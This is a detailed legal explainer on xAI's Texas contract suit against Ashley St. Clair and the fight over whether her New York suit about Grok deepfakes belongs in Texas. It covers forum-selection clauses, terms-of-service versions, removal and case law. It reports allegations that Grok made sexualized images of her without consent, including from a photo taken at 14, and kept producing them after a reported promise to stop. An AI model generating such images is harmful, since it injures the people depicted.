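# xAI's Texas lawsuit against Ashley St. Clair and the dispute over where her Grok deepfake case is heard

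## The two lawsuits filed on January 15, 2026

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator in New York, sued Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, on January 15, 2026. She alleges that the company's chatbot, Grok, generated sexualized images of her without her consent and that the images spread on the social network X. The same day, xAI moved her lawsuit from a New York state court to a federal one. It also sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms of service that allowed her to sue the company only there.

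This report calls St. Clair's suit over the images the New York case, even when it moves to other courts. xAI's suit against her is the Texas suit, in which the company claims that she broke a contract by suing in New York.

### The people and the companies

St. Clair was 27 when she sued. The Associated Press reported that she lives in New York City, has a million followers on X and has a son with Musk, then 16 months old. Nolan describes her as a conservative influencer who took up right-wing causes in her early twenties (*Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking...*, 2026). Musk wrote on X that week that he would seek full custody of the child, but neither lawsuit is about custody.

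Grok is a chatbot that answers typed requests with text or pictures. It has its own app and website, and it also works inside X. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), it arrived on X in December 2024, at first for paying subscribers. They could tag Grok's account in a post, ask it to edit an image, and get the result as a public reply. Image generation opened to all X users a year later. The person typing the request could therefore be a stranger to the person in the photograph, as St. Clair says happened to her.

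Sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-altered pictures, video or audio that misrepresent someone) existed before Grok. Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design* that they became widely available in 2017, and that 98% of online deepfakes were pornographic by 2023. In late December 2025, sexual deepfakes became easier to make and more numerous. Nolan reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. On January 14, the day before St. Clair sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. St. Clair told Nolan later that month that people were still making such images through the separate Grok app and website.

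"xAI" can refer to any of several companies. *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, a note by Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the loan, describes how they are related. X.AI Corp. owns all of X.AI LLC, and in March 2025 xAI acquired X through a joint holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp. The chatbot business and the social network therefore had the same parent company in January 2026. The exact names matter because St. Clair's case has the holding company in its title, while X.AI LLC is the first plaintiff listed in the Texas case. After both cases had begun, Musk made xAI part of SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July.

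The group also had two sets of terms of service. The xAI terms, made with X.AI LLC, cover Grok and the company's other consumer services. The X terms cover the social network and have their own Texas clause. xAI based the Texas suit on the xAI terms, though some press coverage conflates the two sets.

### What St. Clair alleges

In her complaint, St. Clair alleges that X users found a photograph of her at 14, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues xAI over Grok deepfakes* (BBC News, 2026) quotes her lawyers as writing, "Grok obliged." She alleges that other images showed her as an adult in sexualized positions, and that one put her, a Jewish woman, in a bikini covered with swastikas. She told Nolan that users worked from pictures on her X profile and made more of these images the more she spoke out.

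St. Clair says she asked for the images to be taken down, which bears on what xAI knew. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) mentions both public and private requests. By her account in the Associated Press report, X first replied that the images did not violate its policies and later promised not to allow her images to be used or altered without her consent. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* attributes a similar promise to Grok, so the two reports differ on whether a company or its chatbot made it. She alleges that the images kept coming anyway. Her lawyers argue that Grok's developers had "explicit knowledge" that she did not consent.

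St. Clair also alleges that X retaliated after she complained by taking away her premium subscription and verification checkmark and stopping her from earning money on her account. Some paying X users receive a share of the advertising revenue from their posts.

Her legal claims treat Grok mainly as a faulty product. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, manufacturing defect, marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, "among others". A design defect makes a product dangerous even when its maker builds it as planned. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, and a marketing defect usually means too little warning. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. The Associated Press also reports a claim for infliction of emotional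 distress.

The more unusual claim is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms the public, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, applies it to the mass production of sexual images without consent, and says that xAI is both a public nuisance and "a not reasonably safe product".

The product theory matters beyond St. Clair's own claims. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Nolan that AI platforms lack the protections from litigation that social media companies have. If he is right, the case tests whether ordinary negligence and product design law applies to a company whose own software generates the image. This is a campaigner's reading of the law, and Ahmed is a critic of Musk's companies, but it explains why St. Clair's lawyers focus more on what Grok made than on what users posted.

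St. Clair wants a jury trial. Storyboard18 reported that she seeks compensatory damages to cover her losses and punitive damages to punish xAI, in amounts she has not disclosed. She also asked for court orders immediately barring xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her. The federal judge in New York declined to grant such an order at once but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one, according to Mealey's (*Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026).

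xAI's full reply to the Associated Press was "Legacy Media Lies". The day before the suit, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", as Delouya and Gold reported in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. His statement about naked images does not quite address St. Clair's allegation about the photograph of her at 14, which BBC News and the Associated Press both describe as a bikini image.

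### Why the two sides are fighting over the court

xAI responded in court within hours. It filed a notice moving the New York case from state court to the federal court in Manhattan, a transfer by the defendant known as removal. It also sued St. Clair in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, alleging that she had broken xAI's terms by suing elsewhere.

Both moves rely on a forum-selection clause, a contract term naming the courts in which the parties must bring their disputes. Such clauses are common in consumer terms of service. The person who sues normally gets the first choice of court and tends to choose one close to home, so without a clause, a company with users everywhere would face lawsuits in many places. The clause removes that choice in advance but does not settle who is right about the underlying dispute.

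Where a case is heard can still affect the result. A distant court costs more to reach, which burdens an individual more than a company. Judges and juries differ from court to court, and courts in different regions follow different precedents, including on whether online terms bind a user. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, points out that a defendant who can move a case changes the economics of the claim before a judge has looked at the facts. Critics think companies choose courts with the judges in mind. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of northern Texas was "a form of judge shopping".

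Someone who has agreed to a clause like this starts at a disadvantage in federal court. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that forum-selection clauses "should control except in unusual cases". A California federal judge quoted that line in February 2025 when sending another user's case against X to Texas, in an order that appears in Counsel Stack's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026). The motion was unopposed, so the order is a poor guide to how courts would rule on contested motions. A user who wants to stay out of Texas therefore has a better chance arguing that she never agreed to the clause, or that it does not cover her dispute.

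Removing the case from state to federal court also made a direct transfer to Texas possible. St. Clair filed in New York's Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court. State courts can hear almost any dispute under state law. Federal courts can hear only certain kinds, including state-law disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000, which lawyers call diversity jurisdiction. A federal judge hearing such a case still applies state law to claims like negligence. But federal trial courts are districts of one national system, so a federal judge in Manhattan can send a case to a federal judge in Texas. A New York state judge cannot, and could at most help xAI by dismissing or pausing the case, leaving St. Clair to start again elsewhere.

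### Two lawsuits, not a suit and a countersuit

xAI's Texas filing was a separate lawsuit, though BBC News called it a "counter-suit" and the Associated Press and Nolan both wrote that the company "countersued", which suggests a counterclaim. A defendant files a counterclaim inside the existing case, usually with its answer to the complaint. The same judge then has both sides' claims, and if the case moves to another court, the counterclaim moves with it.

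xAI opened a second case in another state instead. Law360's docket pages, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) and *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), show how little the two have in common on paper:

| | New York case | Texas suit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | St. Clair | X.AI LLC and others |
| Case number | 1:26-cv-00386 | 7:26-cv-00005 |
| Federal court | Southern District of New York (after removal) | Northern District of Texas |
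| Judge | Andrew L. Carter Jr. | Reed O'Connor |
| Type of case | Personal injury | Contract |

St. Clair had to defend herself in a Texas court while arguing in New York that her own case did not belong in Texas. A ruling in one case does not automatically end the other. In August 2026, weeks after the New York court had enforced the clause, xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its separate suit continue, as Law360 reported in *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Goldberg told BBC News that she had never heard of a defendant "suing somebody for notifying them of their intention to use the legal system". In her court papers, St. Clair called the suit "jurisdictional bullying", which Curley (2026) quoted in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*.

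### Timeline

CNN reported that St. Clair sued on a Wednesday, but her lawyers give the filing date as January 15, a Thursday. The entries for January 20, April 30 and July 8 use the dates of news reports, so the events may have happened slightly earlier.

- January 15, 2026: St. Clair sues in New York state court; xAI removes the case to federal court and files the Texas suit.
- January 20, 2026: Mealey's reports that the New York federal judge has asked why the case should not go to Texas, and has denied St. Clair an immediate injunction.
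- January 23, 2026: C.A. Goldberg, St. Clair's law firm, publishes her amended complaint.
- April 30, 2026: Curley reports that St. Clair has asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit.
- June 23, 2026: The New York federal court enforces the forum-selection clause, according to PPC Land.
- July 8, 2026: Mealey's, in *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026), reports that the judge has refused to pause the transfer to Texas while St. Clair's petition to the federal appeals court in New York is pending.
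- August 10, 2026: xAI asks the Texas court to let its suit against St. Clair continue, Law360 reports.

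## xAI's position: St. Clair agreed to sue only in Texas

xAI's case against St. Clair is a short contract argument. She opened an account, and by opening it she accepted terms of service that sent any dispute with the company or its affiliates (companies under the same ownership) to courts in Texas. She then announced that she would sue in New York. The argument works the same way whether or not Grok wronged her, because xAI is suing over where she took her complaint.

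### The Texas complaint

X.AI LLC filed the complaint with at least one other plaintiff. In its central passage, quoted by TheWrap, xAI alleges that St. Clair "signed up for an account on Plaintiff's platform" and so agreed to the "xAI Terms of Service". xAI says those terms required her to bring disputes with X.AI LLC and its affiliates "exclusively in this Court or the state courts located in Tarrant County". "This Court" is the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, and Tarrant County is the area around Fort Worth.

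Signing up is the only act of agreement in that passage. In other lawsuits, xAI has also argued that users agree by continuing to use the service. When Austin Skaggs, a Californian, sued over the privacy of his Grok queries, the company argued that he accepted its terms when he created an account in September 2025 and again each time he typed a query, PPC Land reports. The judge found the notices on both screens too inconspicuous to bind him. St. Clair's position is weaker than Skaggs's because, according to the same judge's summary of the New York ruling, she conceded that she had seen the terms. xAI therefore has much less need to defend the design of its sign-up page against her.

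The alleged breach is a little odd because, in the passage of the complaint that TheWrap quotes, xAI objects that St. Clair "declared her intention to sue xAI Holdings some 1600 miles away", not that she had sued. Her lawyers told The Independent that New York law required them to give notice that she would seek a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order), and that xAI filed in Texas "preemptively" once it had that notice. If the notice is the declaration in the complaint, as seems likely, xAI treated a legally required warning as a breach. By August, xAI was arguing that she violated the terms when she sued, Law360 reported.

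xAI claimed damages of over $75,000. That amount is the threshold for diversity jurisdiction, which xAI had to establish because breach of contract is a state-law claim. Lawyers in that position plead that the amount exceeds $75,000, often without naming a sum. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT said xAI was suing "for $75,000", while an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal more accurately described the claim as one for "an undisclosed money judgment". Whether a party can recover damages at all for being sued in the wrong court is a separate legal dispute.

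The same threshold helps explain why the clause also allows suits in state court. A contract cannot give a federal court power to hear a small state-law dispute, so a user with a $500 complaint against xAI would have to take it to a Texas state court.

### Which terms of service xAI relies on

Press reports disagree about which contract St. Clair allegedly broke. The Independent, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that she accepted the terms when she signed up for an X account. Fortune (2026) described the Texas requirement as a change X made to its terms in 2024. The Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal instead mentions her "xAI user agreement".

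The complaint should settle which terms xAI relies on, and the passage TheWrap quotes refers to xAI's terms, not X's. The lead plaintiff, X.AI LLC, is also the company that users contract with under xAI's terms, whereas X Corp. runs the social network. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in the version effective June 9 of that year, states that xAI and X Corp. are separate companies. The confusion is understandable because those terms let people log in to xAI's service with their X credentials, so someone can hold an xAI account that began with an X account.

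xAI and its affiliates rely on the X terms in other cases. In another deepfake lawsuit, KQED reports, the plaintiffs' lawyers say the company has not shown that their clients agreed to X's Texas clause. One of those clients opened his account in March 2009, long before xAI existed.

Which contract applies affects more than where St. Clair's case is heard. The June 2025 xAI terms waive jury trial and exclude punitive damages, both of which she has requested. They also cap what the company owes a user at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. The limits on damages apply only as far as the law permits, and courts do not enforce every such limit. But if a court uses the xAI terms to decide where her claims are heard, xAI could argue that the rest of the terms apply to those claims too.

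### The versions in force in January 2026

Both sets of terms have changed several times. The xAI clause that appears most fully in later court rulings dates from April 10, 2026, after St. Clair sued.

X's Texas clause is the older one. It took effect on November 15, 2024 and replaced a clause that had required lawsuits in California, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024). The new clause limited users to the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or a state court in Tarrant County, as ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas* reported. The next version took effect on January 15, 2026, the day both lawsuits were filed. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, it also covers "pending and future disputes", regardless of when the underlying conduct took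 place. CryptoSlate calls the new text a draft, which suggests that X had published it in advance and that the timing was a coincidence. In early January, when Grok produced the images, the 2024 version still applied to X.

The version of xAI's terms that applies is from November 2025. *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (Zhu, 2025) reports that Visualping, whose software monitors web pages for changes, detected it on November 5. In this version, which replaced the one from June, xAI extended the Texas requirement to disputes with its affiliates, gave itself the right to sue users in the countries where they live, and cut the time limit for users' federal claims from two years to one.

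The complaint is consistent with that date. It alleges a duty that covers xAI's affiliates, which the June clause does not mention. It also refers to state courts only in Tarrant County, while the April 2026 clause also includes Wichita County.

| Date | Document | Texas clause |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2024 | X terms | Moves lawsuits against X from California to Texas |
| June 9, 2025 | xAI terms | Sends disputes between the user and xAI to courts in Tarrant County |
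| November 5, 2025 (detected) | xAI terms | Adds affiliates; lets xAI sue users in their own countries |
| January 15, 2026 | X terms | Adds pending disputes and past conduct |
| April 10, 2026 | xAI terms | Includes Wichita County state courts and detailed wording on scope |
| October 27, 2026 | xAI terms | Adds arbitration as a fallback |

The quoted allegation omits the date St. Clair signed up, which complicates xAI's position. If she joined before November 2025, she first accepted older terms, which may not have required Texas courts. In a lawsuit over subscription renewals, xAI argued that a customer named Devin Rose had agreed to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, when he opened a free account on March 11, 2025. That implies that xAI's terms called for arbitration at the time. A federal judge rejected the argument because the sign-up page did not give Rose conspicuous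 notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

Under xAI's June 2025 terms, anyone who keeps using the service after the terms change accepts the new version. Using the service had counted as agreement since at least April 7, 2025, when an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) took effect. So to hold St. Clair to the November version, xAI needs her to have signed up for or used the service after the change.

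### What the clause covers

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective April 10, has the fullest wording of the clause. It cannot have bound St. Clair in January, but it is a good guide to what xAI wants from the clause. Comparing it with the June 2025 text shows which parts of xAI's argument depend on later wording.

The word "exclusively" appears in both. Some contracts permit lawsuits in a particular court and leave others open, but the xAI terms require users to sue only in the Texas courts.

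Users also agree that those courts have power over them. A court normally can't make a defendant answer a lawsuit unless she has some connection to its state, and St. Clair lives in New York. If the contract binds her, her consent supplies that connection, and xAI can use the same clause both to move her case to Texas and to sue her there. In the April text, users also waive any objection that the chosen court is inconvenient.

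The June 2025 version of the clause covered "all claims or disputes between You and xAI", and did not require a dispute to concern the user's own account or conversations. Read literally, it covers almost any claim St. Clair could bring against X.AI LLC. The April version is narrower in one respect, since it covers disputes "related to these Terms, the Service, or any patents", where the service means Grok and xAI's other consumer products. But courts generally read "related to" more broadly than phrases such as "arising under".

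The April text comes close to describing St. Clair's situation, because the forum-selection clause covers disputes over content, "whether your or others' Content", and over "your or others' use of the Service". Her complaint is about pictures that other people had Grok make of her. If these words bound her, xAI could cite them directly against the objection that she did not type the prompts. But they may not have bound her, because Zhu does not list them among the November changes, and xAI could have added them then or at any point up to April 10. The wording also has a small flaw, in that the April document defines "User Content" as users' prompts together with Grok's responses, but the clause says only "Content". xAI had changed this to "User Content" by October.

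Most of St. Clair's claims, such as negligence and defective design, are torts, meaning civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Someone in her position might argue that a contract has no bearing on where she brings such claims. The April wording counters that argument because it applies whether a claim rests on "contract, tort, statute, common law, or otherwise". It also covers past conduct and "pending and future disputes", the phrase that X had adopted in January. Including "pending" disputes is an ambitious attempt to change the forum for lawsuits that people have already filed.

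Without the reference to affiliates, xAI would have had a gap in its case, because St. Clair sued the holding company but the contract is with X.AI LLC. The June 2025 clause covers only disputes between the user and xAI, which the document defines as X.AI LLC. Another provision in the same document, which requires users to cover certain losses, does include xAI's "parents, subsidiaries and affiliates", so its lawyers evidently knew how to include the parent company. They added affiliates to the forum-selection clause in November, and Zhu notes that the change also protects X Corp. In the April text, the affiliates are "intended third-party beneficiaries", a legal term for outsiders who are entitled to enforce a contract.

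The clause also lets xAI, but not users, choose at its "sole discretion" to sue in any competent court in the country where the user lives. Zhu calls this a one-way street. For an American, that country is the United States, so under the April wording xAI could sue a New Yorker in New York, or in Texas if a court there has jurisdiction over her. xAI has since given up this right for most users. The October version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), keeps it only in the part for European users and replaces X.AI LLC with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as the contracting company.

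The October version also sends disputes to arbitration if a court refuses to enforce the Texas clause. That would not help against someone like Skaggs, who persuaded a judge that he had never agreed to the terms.

### Grok on X

One line in the xAI terms is awkward for xAI: "Use of Grok on the X platform is not governed by these Terms." The next sentence requires anyone who wants to use Grok on X to agree to the X terms. Both sentences appear in the June 2025 and April 2026 versions, so they almost certainly applied in January 2026 as well. St. Clair's allegations are largely about what Grok did on X at the request of X users. If the xAI terms do not govern the use of Grok there, it is hard to see why they should govern a dispute about the results.

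The line could be read more narrowly. In June and April it appeared under the heading "Paid subscriptions through X", among provisions on billing and refunds, which suggests it was meant to tell paying customers which company they were dealing with. By October it had its own heading, "Grok on X", which makes it harder to read as purely financial. The April clause also applies despite "any other agreement to the contrary", so xAI wrote it to override a conflicting contract.

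Whether St. Clair's dispute falls under the xAI terms or the X terms may not matter much for where her own case is heard, because the X terms also send disputes to Texas. It matters more for the Texas suit, because xAI sued her there for breaking the xAI terms. If her dispute falls only under the X terms, she may have broken a contract with X, but not the one in xAI's complaint.

### Why companies say such clauses are fair

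American courts were long reluctant to enforce forum-selection clauses. The Supreme Court changed that in *The Bremen v. Zapata Off-Shore Co.* (1972). Zapata, a Houston company, had hired a German company to tow a drilling rig from Louisiana to Italy, under a contract that sent disputes to a court in London. A storm damaged the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the tug Bremen took it to Tampa, and Zapata sued there. The Supreme Court held that the London clause should apply unless Zapata could show that enforcing it would be unreasonable. Two experienced companies had negotiated the contract, and both had benefited from knowing in advance which court would hear a dispute.

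Lower courts still apply the test. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia required the party resisting the clause to show that it was unreasonable. The court also noted that a clause does not change which federal districts are proper under the venue statute. A plaintiff can therefore sue in a court the law allows and still breach a contract by doing so, which is the kind of breach xAI alleges.

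*The Bremen* was a dispute between businesses, and *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991) is much closer to St. Clair's case. Eulala Shute, a passenger from Washington State, slipped on a mat aboard a Carnival ship off the coast of Mexico and sued at home. Her ticket had a printed clause requiring lawsuits to be filed in Florida, which passengers had no realistic chance to negotiate. The Supreme Court enforced it anyway, by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a cruise line carries people from many places and could otherwise face lawsuits in all of them, and that a clause tells everyone in advance where to sue and spares them the cost of arguing about it. The Court added that the company's savings probably lead to lower fares for passengers.

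This reasoning applies easily to a chatbot. Grok has users everywhere, and xAI offers basic accounts for free. St. Clair and xAI have spent months arguing about the right court, which is the sort of expense the Supreme Court thought a clause could prevent. *Carnival Cruise* also shows that a standard-form clause can cover an individual's personal injury claim against a large company. The Shutes, like St. Clair, conceded that they had notice of the terms.

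The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Court said it would check such clauses for fundamental fairness, and it found no sign that Carnival had picked Florida to discourage legitimate claims, since the company had its headquarters there. X's headquarters are in Bastrop, outside the Northern District of Texas, and Fortune reported that neither Musk nor the company had explained the choice. Carnival's clause bound both the cruise line and the passenger, whereas xAI's November 2025 terms left the company free to sue elsewhere. The injuries also differ, since Shute fell on a ship she had paid to board, while St. Clair is suing over pictures that strangers asked Grok to make.

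## St. Clair's position: the terms do not govern images others made of her

St. Clair argues that her contract with xAI does not cover her claims. She told Nolan that the company's suit was "really just ridiculous" because she is suing over images that Grok made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform. On this view, her having an account hardly matters, because other people typed the requests and Grok would presumably have answered them the same way if she had never signed up.

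Goldberg said her client would be "vigorously defending her forum in New York", according to *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company over sexual deepfake*, an Associated Press story published by NewsNation.

### The person in the picture

St. Clair's argument is strongest when read alongside the claims she brought. A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker without having bought one of its cars, because the claim comes from the injury. St. Clair puts herself in a similar position. In a document attached to her lawsuit, which NewsNation quotes, she attributes her distress to "xAI's role in creating and distributing these digitally altered images of me", an allegation that does not depend on her having used Grok.

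St. Clair's situation is roughly that of a pedestrian who owns a car of the same make as the one that hit her, and who signed a sales contract that sends all disputes with the manufacturer to Texas. Her own car had nothing to do with the accident, and it would be odd if owning it decided where she could sue, but the contract, read literally, covers her.

xAI's own wording gives her some support. The terms effective April 7, 2025 begin by stating that they "apply to your use of Grok" and the company's other services for individuals, and xAI used the same phrase in April 2026. The November 2025 version, in force when Grok made the images, very probably had it too. St. Clair could treat the phrase as a limit on everything after it, so that the June 2025 clause on "all claims or disputes between You and xAI" would mean all disputes about the user's own use. The difficulty is that an opening sentence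 usually just introduces a contract. If xAI had meant to limit the clause to a user's own activity, it could have put the limit in the clause.

In August 2026, xAI replied that St. Clair had violated terms she signed and that the lawsuit belongs in Texas, according to Law360's summary of its filing. That reply addresses whether she agreed to the terms, but her objection is about whether the clause covers every dispute between her and xAI or only those connected with the service she signed up for.

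Objections to scope sometimes succeed. In *Varia Holdings LLC v. Apple Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York refused Apple's request for a transfer because the forum-selection clause in a nondisclosure agreement did not apply to the plaintiff's claims. The court distinguished between what a clause means, which depends on the law the parties chose for their contract, and whether a court should enforce it, which depends on federal law. That distinction could help St. Clair because, if the clause does not cover her dispute, she does not need to show that it is unfair, and the Supreme Court's strong presumption in favor of such clauses does not apply. But a nondisclosure agreement has a much narrower subject than a chatbot's terms of service, so the ruling offers little guidance on how a court should read xAI's clause. The New York court in St. Clair's case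 enforced that clause against her in June 2026.

### Other people's content

The April 2026 version of the clause is the hardest for her to argue against, because it covers disputes over other people's content and their use of the service. She relies on the X users' requests to show that the dispute is not about her own use. If this version bound her, xAI would cite the same requests to show that the dispute is about other people's use, and her central argument would be weak.

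Her best reply is that this version took effect almost three months after she sued. xAI could answer that she accepted the new terms by continuing to use the service, and that those terms cover pending disputes. The plaintiffs in the California deepfake case are fighting a similar argument. KQED reports that their lawyers at Berger Montague say xAI has not shown that their clients agreed to terms "changed in the middle of the lawsuit". Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor, told the station that courts are "inconsistent" on whether a company can bind existing users by updating its terms.

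She could also argue that Grok made the images, so they are not other people's content. Goldberg's accusation that xAI is "manufacturing" the images is consistent with this, and the word suits a product liability case. xAI appears to take the opposite view when it is the plaintiff. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what...*, reported that the company had sued a man in South Carolina, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, while it faced other lawsuits in which plaintiffs argued that xAI itself was responsible for what Grok makes.

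Whether xAI is liable depends heavily on who made the images. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most liability for what other people post. Baldocchi writes that courts have usually limited deepfake claims to the individual offenders for this reason, and that St. Clair may have found a way around the problem by treating Grok as a defective product. So she has good reason to insist that xAI made the images. But winning that point would not get her out of the April clause, which also covers other people's use of the service, because someone else typed the request for each image even if xAI made it.

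The sentence in xAI's terms that excludes Grok on X is more promising, since her complaint describes requests by X users. But it may not cover everything she complains about, because she told Nolan that people were also using the standalone Grok app and website, which the xAI terms govern. If her case includes images made there, the exclusion removes only part of the case from xAI's contract, and X's own Texas clause may cover that part.

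In October 2026 xAI rewrote the opening sentence St. Clair could have relied on. According to xAI, the terms now apply to "your or others' access, interactions and/or use" of Grok. St. Clair could argue that the company would not have added "others'" if the old sentence had already covered them. This point is fair but modest, because companies also revise contracts to make explicit what they think the old wording meant. At the least, the change suggests that xAI's lawyers thought an argument like hers was worth ruling out.

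### Whether she agreed to the terms

Users who have avoided Texas in other Grok cases did so by showing that they never agreed to the terms. Skaggs, the Californian who sued over the privacy of his queries, argued only that he had no notice of the Texas venue clause, not that the clause was unfair, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. Both sides agreed that his case should go to Texas if he had made a valid contract, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*.

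St. Clair's case is nearly the reverse. She conceded that she saw the terms but, unlike Skaggs, disputes whether they cover her claims. The concession made scope more important, because she could no longer argue lack of notice to keep her case where she filed it.

She may not have given up much in New York, where another judge in the Southern District required little evidence that a user had agreed to X's terms. The user, Chen, had sued over X's termination of his account, and in October 2026 the judge sent the case to Texas. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, writes that the judge relied on a link to the terms near the sign-up button and on Chen's click on "Got It" in a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that "Got it" amounts to accepting an offer, and suspects that a competent lawyer might have done better than Chen, who represented himself.

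It is also somewhat unclear which contract St. Clair accepted. The Texas complaint refers to xAI's terms, but Goldman says the suit invokes X's terms because she had created an X account. If she had only an X account, she could argue that she accepted X's terms and never made the contract xAI accuses her of breaking. Goldman's description is weak evidence for this, since he also attributes the terms for xAI's SuperGrok subscription to X in the same post.

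### The complaint about xAI's tactics

In asking the Texas court to throw out the suit, St. Clair accused xAI of trying to weaponize the clause to preempt her own case, Curley reported. Goldberg called the Texas suit "jolting" and told BBC News that "their mistreatment of her online is mimicked in their legal strategy".

This criticism is easy to understand, but xAI could reply that a promise to sue in Texas would mean little if she could ignore it without consequences.

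The objection is a weaker legal reason to keep the New York case in New York, because courts look mainly at the clause and the chosen court. In a contract dispute involving Avalara, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi set out the test that federal courts in Mississippi and Texas use. Under that test, a court can refuse to enforce a clause if, among other grounds, the chosen court would be unfair, the chosen law is so unfair that the plaintiff would lose her remedy, or enforcement would conflict with a strong public policy of the state where she sued. xAI's aggression in filing a second lawsuit does not obviously fall under any of these grounds, and is more relevant to whether xAI should be able to pursue the Texas suit at all.

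Goldberg's public statement makes one of those grounds harder to use. She told reporters that "any jurisdiction will recognize" the core of St. Clair's claims. She may be right, but to argue that she would lose her remedy in Texas, St. Clair has to show that a court there might not recognize her claims. xAI could cite Goldberg's statement against that argument.

### People with accounts and people without

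Grok can edit a photograph of someone who has never used Grok or X. Nolan mentions a selfie that a schoolgirl uploaded, which Grok then "undressed". Suppose a woman with no account finds that a stranger has done the same to a picture from her employer's website. She can make the simplest version of St. Clair's argument, which is that she is suing over what others did with Grok and has no contract with xAI that limits where she can sue. However broad the clause is, a contract between xAI and the stranger does not normally bind her. Words such as "others' Content" widen what a user agrees to, but they do not make those other people parties to the contract.

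xAI could still ask a court to move her case for ordinary reasons, such as the location of witnesses, but it would have to do so without the presumption that comes with a forum-selection clause. St. Clair's account gives xAI a contract to start from, which leaves her arguing over what the contract covers.

St. Clair also alleges that X retaliated against her by restricting her account. On almost any reading, that allegation concerns her own use of X. The claims that reporters list, such as defective design and negligence, do not depend on it, but the allegation makes it harder to present her as a bystander with no connection to the platform.

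Her dealings with Grok raise a similar problem. She told BBC News that Grok undressed her in an image even though she had told it she did not consent, and Baldocchi notes an allegation in her complaint that Grok promised to stop. These exchanges help her show that xAI knew she objected, but they also involve her using the chatbot, even if only to object. She can reasonably reply that her claims come from the pictures, not those conversations, and that a victim should not have to stay silent to keep her choice of court.

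The difference affects xAI's tactics in the California deepfake case, where xAI argued that three plaintiffs who used X had agreed to its terms, KQED reports. In September 2026 the judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, as Law360 reported in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The October 2026 terms may be an attempt to reach people who have no account. According to xAI, a person agrees to that version by accepting it or by otherwise accessing, interacting with or using the platform. Someone who replies to Grok asking it to take down a picture of her is arguably interacting with it. But xAI would still have to show that she had notice of the terms before she replied, and it failed to show that even for Skaggs, who had signed up for an account.

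## How the New York case moved to federal court and was ordered to Texas

St. Clair sued in a New York state court. xAI moved the case to federal court less than a day later, and five months after that a federal judge ordered it transferred to Texas. xAI could move the case to federal court without a judge's approval, but to get it sent to Texas, the company needed a judge to agree that the forum-selection clause bound St. Clair and covered her claims.

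### The notice of removal

A defendant can remove a case from state to federal court without a judge's prior approval, although the Associated Press wrote that xAI's lawyers were "asking a judge to hear the case" in Manhattan. The defendant files a notice in the federal court, giving the grounds for jurisdiction and attaching the papers from the state case. It then tells the plaintiff and files a copy with the state court, which must then stop work on the case. If the defendant is wrong about jurisdiction, the plaintiff has to object afterwards, or the federal judge has to notice the problem.

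A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to remove a case to federal court. xAI did so within hours, probably because of the warning from St. Clair's lawyers. As a result, a federal judge ruled on her request for an emergency order.

A case removed from state court can go only to the federal district that covers the state courthouse, so xAI's notice of removal sent the case to federal court in Manhattan, even though the company wanted it in Texas.

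Law360's summary of xAI's August 2026 filing in the Texas suit describes St. Clair as breaking the terms "when she sued the company in New York federal court". She sued in state court, and xAI moved the case to federal court. The error makes little difference to the contract claim, since the clause rules out both courts.

### Whether the federal court had jurisdiction

The claims reporters list, such as negligence and defective design, arise under state law, so diversity jurisdiction was the obvious ground for removal. It requires more than $75,000 in dispute and complete diversity, meaning that no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant.

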